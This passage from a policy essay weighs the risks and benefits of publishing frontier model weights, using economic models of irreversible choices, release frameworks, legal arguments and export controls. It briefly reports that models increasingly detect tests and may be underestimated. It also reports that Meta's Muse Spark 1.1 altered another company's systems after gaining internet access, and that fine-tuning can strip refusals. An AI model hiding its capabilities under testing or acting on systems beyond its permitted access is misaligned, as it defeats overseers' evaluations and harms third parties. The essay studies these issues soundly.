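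This rebuttal leaves out Fable's first release. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic had launched the model 37 days before K3. It took Fable offline after three days. Including that release, the public could use Fable for about 18 days before K3 appeared. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough to collect Fable's answers for the final stage of training. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models, which had been available for longer.

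Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, Uren reports. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people believed the distillation accusation. Lambert thought distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design more. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also thought distillation alone could not account for the results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and probably about six months behind the closed frontier.

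K3's uneven abilities are consistent with some distillation. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and work as an agent. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included little about hacking. This could explain why K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. However, a company that built its model independently, without much training in hacking, could have gotten the same result.

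Better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, according to The Business Times. If that is right, a company that keeps its weights private can slow the spread of its model's abilities, though Z.AI's other releases show that it cannot stop rivals from making progress.

It is still unclear how much of K3's capability came from Claude. If a large share did, American companies could slow their rivals by guarding their hosted models better. If Moonshot did most of the work itself, as Ball and Lambert believe, guarding those models would make less difference, and the objection that others will soon build the same capability would be stronger.

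### Who can reproduce a model

Even if some rivals can build an equivalent model, far more people can download one. Building one takes money, chips and skill, and money alone has not been enough. When Moonshot's K3 came out, Lambert ranked only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models above it. Google and Meta, which had far more money than Moonshot, were further behind, as was Thinking Machines, a newer American company. Moonshot had only about 300 employees. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thought their talent had made up for much of the company's shortage of computing power.

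The number of capable developers can grow quickly, though. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed only six months to get close to the best open models. This seems to support the objection, but DeepSeek had published its weights and methods, which gave the newcomers a good model to study and build on. Their speed is partly a result of earlier releases, so it doesn't show how fast they would have progressed without them.

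Unlike downloading published weights, reproducing a frontier model also requires a project that leaves traces. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that a relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A government that recruited top researchers for a secret project might have trouble hiding their absence.

Traces don't always show what happened. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that the White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Still, the two sides could investigate chips and data centres, and in November the US government restricted that kind of rental, though it has no similar way to restrict copying a file.

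This protection weakens as training gets cheaper. Barnett warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. At that point, withholding the weights would achieve little, because anyone who knew the methods could train their own model.

A rival that reproduces a capability may keep its model on its own servers. The public would then get the capability only if someone else published the weights of such a model, or if training became cheap enough for ordinary users. Even if several closed models were as good as Fable, that alone would not make it harmless to publish the weights of another.

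### When every developer points to the others

Developers who expect a capability to spread anyway can also cause it to spread by acting on that expectation. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each publishes because it expects the other to. Each can reason that its own release makes no difference, since the capability would have become public anyway. Yet if both had held back, it would have stayed private. That reasoning holds only if the other company would have published regardless.

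Some evidence suggests that companies respond to each other. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models on its own servers, but the weekend after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba announced that it would publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen 3.8. The timing doesn't prove that K3 caused the decision. President Xi Jinping had publicly backed open-source AI that week, which may also have influenced Alibaba.

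Small releases can add up in the same way. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the capability index. If ten developers in turn each published a model 3 points better than the last, each could truthfully say that its release added little, but together they would have closed almost the whole gap. NTIA's third condition has this weakness because it compares each new model with those already public, and every release raises that baseline.

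NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. One way to act on this warning would be to measure the total increase in risk from a fixed baseline, such as the models public at the start of 2026. This would show a government the combined effect of the releases since then, but not which developer was responsible.

Open releases may also slow the development of frontier models. Ball argues that they reduce the profits closed developers can invest in their next models. Lambert agrees, though he does not expect the effect to ruin those companies. A release could therefore spread existing capabilities sooner while slightly delaying new ones, but nobody has measured whether the delay is long enough to matter.

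### When a release is decisive

A rough estimate of what a release adds is:

extra harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until someone else publishes an equivalent

By this measure, K3's release probably mattered only moderately. K3 was the first open model to complete The Last Ones, but Z.AI planned to publish GLM-5.3 about a month later, and GLM-5.3 set Irregular's record for an open model. Z.AI must have been training it before K3's weights came out, so K3 seems to have made this level of hacking ability public only about a month early. Amazon's Ergo presumably added less, since it scored 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already public.

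The result would have been different if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, about three months before any open model could complete The Last Ones. Attackers would have gained the model while defenders were still using it to find and repair flaws, many of which were not yet fixed. Lambert thinks that even publishing a model like Mythos in July would have done relatively little damage, but he warns against releasing the weights of any frontier model that truly has no equal.

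A release is most likely to determine whether or when a capability spreads if the model is far ahead of every other open model, few developers could match it, and matching it would be slow and expensive. The lead matters more if the release takes away months that defenders need to fix software or stock vaccines.

Developers have to estimate that lead before they publish, and even specialists get it wrong. About a week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 fell slightly short of Fable but came much closer than they had predicted.

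## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them, and it has to decide whether to publish before it knows how dangerous the model is or how soon a rival will match it. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop wild land. They found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can make the irreversible choice look better than it is.

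### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Nobody can restore the area after building on it, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build later. If the owner will learn more about the costs and benefits in the meantime, waiting is worth more because the owner can use that information to decide. Economists call this extra worth option value. Comparing only building now with never building leaves out this value.

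The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose a model will be useful for two years, and publishing it brings a benefit *b* in each of them. With probability *q* the model is dangerous, and publishing it causes harm *H*. If the developer waits a year, it learns whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it is safe:

value of publishing now = 2*b* − *qH*

value of waiting = (1 − *q*)*b*

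The table takes *b* = 10 and *q* = 0.05, with benefits and harm in the same units.

| Harm if the model is dangerous (*H*) | Publish now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 9.5 | Publish now |
| 210 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Equal |
| 300 | 5 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 400 | 0 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 600 | −10 | 9.5 | Wait |

Under an ordinary test, the developer publishes if publishing now is worth more than nothing, which is true up to *H* = 400. But waiting is worth 9.5 however large the harm, because a developer who waits never publishes a dangerous model. When *H* is between 210 and 400, the developer would therefore do better to wait, even though the release passes the ordinary test.

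Waiting has this advantage only because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published. If the developer hosted the model instead, it could offer access immediately, watch for harm and switch the model off if needed. It would then have much less reason to wait, unless the harm came all at once.

If a month of testing revealed as much as a year, the developer would give up only about 0.8 of the benefit, and waiting would be better for any harm above about 36. Nobody knows *q* or *H* for a real model, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to publish. But it suggests that a short, informative test is worth running even when the danger is fairly small.

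### Weak tests and rival releases

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it only loses a year of benefits. Publishing in the second year would then be worth *b* − *qH*, which is always 10 less than publishing at once. The ordinary test would be correct, and the developer should publish immediately if *H* is below 400 and never if *H* is above 400.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose a test catches a share *r* of dangerous models and never condemns a safe one. Waiting is then better than publishing now if:

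*H* > *b* + *b* ÷ (*q* × *r*)

A test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models raises the threshold from 210 to 260. If the test catches only half, the threshold rises to 410, but at that level the developer would do better not to publish at all. In this example, waiting a year can be the best choice only if the test catches more than about 51 percent of dangerous models.

Waiting can also help even if the developer learns nothing, provided defenders use the time to repair software or prepare in other ways. In the example, their work alone would justify the delay only if it reduced *H* by more than 200, to below 200.

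The developer also has to consider its rivals. Suppose there is an even chance that another company publishes an equally dangerous model during the wait. If it does, the harm happens anyway, and the developer has lost a year of customers and attention without preventing it. At those odds, if *b* stands for the developer's own benefits, waiting is better only when *H* is above 410. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting is never better.

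If the rival releases an equally useful model, the public gets the same benefits and harm whatever the first developer does. The first developer's choice matters to the public only if the rival holds back, and in that case the threshold is still 210. Competition can therefore remove a company's reason to wait even when the public would still be better off if the company waited.

### The case for publishing

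In July 2026, while the US government was considering measures against Chinese open models, American technology companies issued an open letter organised by the chip maker Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days, and that Anthropic did not sign. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a post by the founder of the website software Drupal.

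The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think a ban would be the wrong response. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can examine an open model for flaws.

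They also argue that closed models are not safe by default. Criminals can break into them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies supply most advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, servers or hosting, so they have a commercial interest in open models. Still, some events of 2026 support their argument. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the attack on its systems, and the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 left customers worldwide without a model they had been using three days earlier.

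Publishing can also produce information, which the simple option-value argument leaves out. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. If outsiders would find a flaw only after a release, a developer that waits may learn less than one that publishes. The waiting developer could learn some of this by giving selected researchers the weights in advance, but it might not select its critics.

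In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025), who used to run public policy at Stability AI, a developer of the Stable Diffusion image generators, objects to a permanent gap between open and closed models. In August 2025, OpenAI had just published an open model weaker than its best closed one, and Meta had delayed its largest model. Brooks saw an unspoken agreement forming among developers to publish only models behind the frontier. He warned that this could lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone else rents essential technology from a handful of companies.

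By then, developers had shared more than 38,000 altered versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures show how much people do with weights that they could not do through a hosted service, though not how many of the versions were useful. Brooks argues that a hospital or law firm often knows better than a large AI company what its own work requires.

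Concentrated power may also be hard to reverse. Once businesses and public agencies have built their work around a few suppliers, switching becomes expensive, and the suppliers can use their profits to stay ahead and to influence the rules. The option-value argument then applies to waiting as well as to publishing. In the earlier example, suppose that a year's delay carries a 1 percent chance of concentrating power enough to cause a permanent loss of 500. The expected loss of 5 raises the threshold for waiting from *H* = 210 to *H* = 310.

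A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to create a monopoly, so this argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short test. Governments can also regulate or break up a powerful company, though slowly, whereas they have no way to collect every copy of a published model.

Waiting preserves the option to publish, but the developer decides whether to use it. Even if the weights prove safe, the company may decide that selling access is more profitable than publishing them. The public benefits from the delay only if somebody eventually publishes the safe models. An agreed date for reconsidering the decision would help, since the company would then have to justify any further delay.

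Brooks thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures might include better software security or controls on weapons materials. In 2025, Brooks found little evidence that open models had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The later rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks weakens that assessment, although open models were only one of the causes British officials named.

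NTIA recognised that evidence of danger may appear only after publication. Brooks partly answers this objection by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government testers and document their decision. If the evaluation is quick and reliable, this would provide much of the benefit of waiting with little loss of openness.

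### Staged access and full-access audits

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the old one.

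Staged access lets a developer find such faults while it can still act. The developer might start with a few outside testers, then offer the model to the public through an API, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Before each step, it can repair the model, strengthen its safeguards or stop.

The hosted stage shows how ordinary customers use the model and how some of them get around its safeguards. It shows less about what a skilled attacker could do by changing the weights. A developer could learn more by giving the weights to approved researchers, but LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them this way in 2023. Limited sharing can therefore become the final release without the developer's consent.

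Casper and colleagues describe ways to offer part of a model while keeping control of the rest. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own computers and the developer runs the others. This slows the model down because the computers have to communicate for every token. If the developer's hidden part is small, attackers can also easily reconstruct it. Another option is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3.

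In a full-access audit, testers receive the weights before the public does and try to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. They may fine-tune it on harmful examples, alter its internal calculations or remove parts of it. This gives a better estimate of the worst case than testing the finished model with questions, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names these audits and training-data filtering as two of the most important measures for open models. Developers have been slow to adopt them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

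An audit can also miss the most effective attack. The result depends on which examples the testers use and how long they train the model, and a safeguard that withstands one method may fail against another. Models can also increasingly detect tests, which may lead testers to underestimate them. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer makes a major change to the training data, the model's tools or the release plan.

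### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can also try to make the model itself safer, so that less depends on predicting what users will do. The most promising method is to filter out dangerous training data, such as documents about biological threats.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested data filtering. AISI reports that it was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, which would be less than $1 million for a $100 million training run.

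The filter also removed many harmless documents, and other results have been mixed. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove most of a scientific field, and less well when they target a narrow topic or a general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss but found in tests that the filtering was ineffective. Casper and colleagues can't compare the experiments precisely because developers often don't say how much they removed.

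Filtering may help least with hacking, where the evidence of misuse is strongest. Much of the material from which a model learns to find flaws in software also helps it learn to write and repair software, so filtering it out could make the model worse at programming and defence. Researchers have tried training models with certain abilities in separate modules, which the developer could leave out of a public release. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at a small scale.

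The other approach is to train the finished model to resist changes. Researchers measure its success partly by how many training steps an attacker needs to overcome this resistance. Each step adjusts the weights once, usually using a small batch of examples. The table gives the approximate results that Casper and colleagues found in the research.

| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning it withstood |
|---|---|
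| Ordinary safety training, or making a model "unlearn" a subject | Less than dozens of steps |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Several hundred steps, when other researchers attacked it |
| Filtering the training data | Thousands of steps |

Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outsiders usually break it much sooner. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite one case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid unlearning.

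Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, at least on the fairly small models that researchers usually test. The same training would cost more on a model as large as Kimi K3, but one person can do it and share the result with everyone, so time and cost are a weak barrier by themselves. An attacker may find it harder to obtain good training material on a dangerous subject, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would help.

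Neither method stops users from giving a model dangerous information. In the 2025 experiment, a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer. Nobody has yet found a defence against this that also survives tampering.

These measures can still change the decision to publish. If filtering reduced the chance that a model was dangerous from 5 percent to 1 percent, the threshold for waiting in the earlier example would rise from *H* = 210 to *H* = 1,010. But the developer would need good evidence of that reduction, so the decision would still depend on the quality of the audit.

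### Proposed rules for release

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green if its risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards, and the developer can publish it. A yellow model needs staged release, access for approved users only, or hosting while the evaluation continues. The developer suspends the release of a red model until it has evaluated the model again.

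To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model could do after tampering, who might misuse it, where people might use it and how well society could cope. The same model could therefore be yellow today and green in two years if hospitals repair their software. Under the framework, testing should be most thorough when an open model would outperform the best closed ones, and lighter when it would be well behind them.

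The zones have no numerical formula, and the developer makes the final judgement. Two companies could reach different answers about the same model, particularly if one needs the publicity of a release. Tse and colleagues also recommend reviewing the combined effect of successive releases. Z.AI helped write the framework, so its future releases will be a useful test of whether it postpones a model when that costs money.

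*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, proposes a similar set of tiers. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it, as medical databases do with sensitive patient records. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could experiment without receiving the weights. If no tier were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

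This proposal relies more on outside standards. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. Their example of what happens without common rules is from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher on a general benchmark. Nobody had tested the two models against the same public standard, and the benchmark score doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous.

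The proposal also requires the developer to show that a release is safe, whereas *Responsibility follows control* puts the burden of proof on the government. Before blocking a release, officials would need clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would rule out a ban that only sends users to an equivalent model abroad. In July 2026, Drupal's founder had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

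When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer can rarely prove that nobody will find a dangerous use for its model, so a strict demand for proof of safety could keep useful models private indefinitely. But a government that must prove danger may not have the weights it needs for a proper test. Mandatory pre-release audits would reduce both problems, because the developer and the government would at least have the same results.

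### The American review and the First Amendment

The United States has a review for advanced models, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn after release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy wrote in August that little was publicly known about the programme beyond its apparent exclusion of open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies against restrictions on Chinese models.

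A test before release is much more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, because it may be the last chance to act on the result. If the government finds a danger in a hosted model after launch, it can order the developer to switch the model off, as it did with Fable.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake gave the hosted model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model through an API. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same testing.

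Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as in a full-access audit. That would address the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's reply, that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, is weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE.

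If the government made the review compulsory, it would probably have to defend the requirement under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The most influential case began in the 1990s, when the State Department barred the doctoral student Daniel Bernstein from publishing an encryption program without a licence. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other as well as to instruct computers. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding, but other courts adopted similar reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

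Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights differ from source code because they mainly instruct a computer, and even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading billions of numbers. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who posts weights as a political protest, or a restriction that prevents people from using a model at all. Most people use hosted models and don't need the weights, but someone whose preferred model has no acceptable host may still need them.

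An article on the legal website Lawfare, by contrast, argues that language models have a good claim to be pure speech because they model human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction. The EFF, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that export controls on language models threaten free expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that the First Amendment may limit some laws on weights, but not that it rules out safety regulation in general.

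Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts did protect the weights, Mark and Scher expect the government could require approval before release, provided developers had fair procedures for challenging a refusal. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, so this is the view of someone who favours strict controls. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

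A court might accept that the harm from publishing weights is irreparable, but the government would still have to show that the harm was direct and immediate. If Mark and Scher are right, requiring approval for releases would avoid this test. They add that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that an agency's usual procedures might be too slow for AI. A year-long review would use up much of a model's useful life, which would also strengthen the developer's case in court.

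### China's draft controls

China's government has fewer legal obstacles to stopping a release. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping supported open-source AI but also called for security and control, and Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials had not yet decided how to balance these aims. They could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable.

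Webster says Beijing has reason to permit open models because they spread Chinese technology abroad, help startups attract investment and put pressure on expensive American competitors. Webster doubts that officials would restrict the models out of fear that dissidents might use them, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change officials' minds.

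On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely.

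| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who decides | Treatment of a risky open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Voluntary framework | The developer | Staged release or suspension |
| Özcan and colleagues | Proposal | The developer, using outside standards | Approved users, a sandbox or no release |
| Brooks | Proposal | The developer, unless the government proves unacceptable risk | Outside evaluation first, if necessary |
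| US review | In operation | The government, with companies' cooperation | Apparently no review |
| Chinese export controls | Draft | The government | A licence, unless the technology is already public |

The exemption reflects the fact that a licence can't bring back weights that anyone can download. American export rules contain a similar exception for software already widely available, as the Harvard Law Review notes. But such exemptions also give developers a reason to publish before the controls take effect. China has tried to prevent this by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list is ready, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials would then at least know about a release while they could still stop it.
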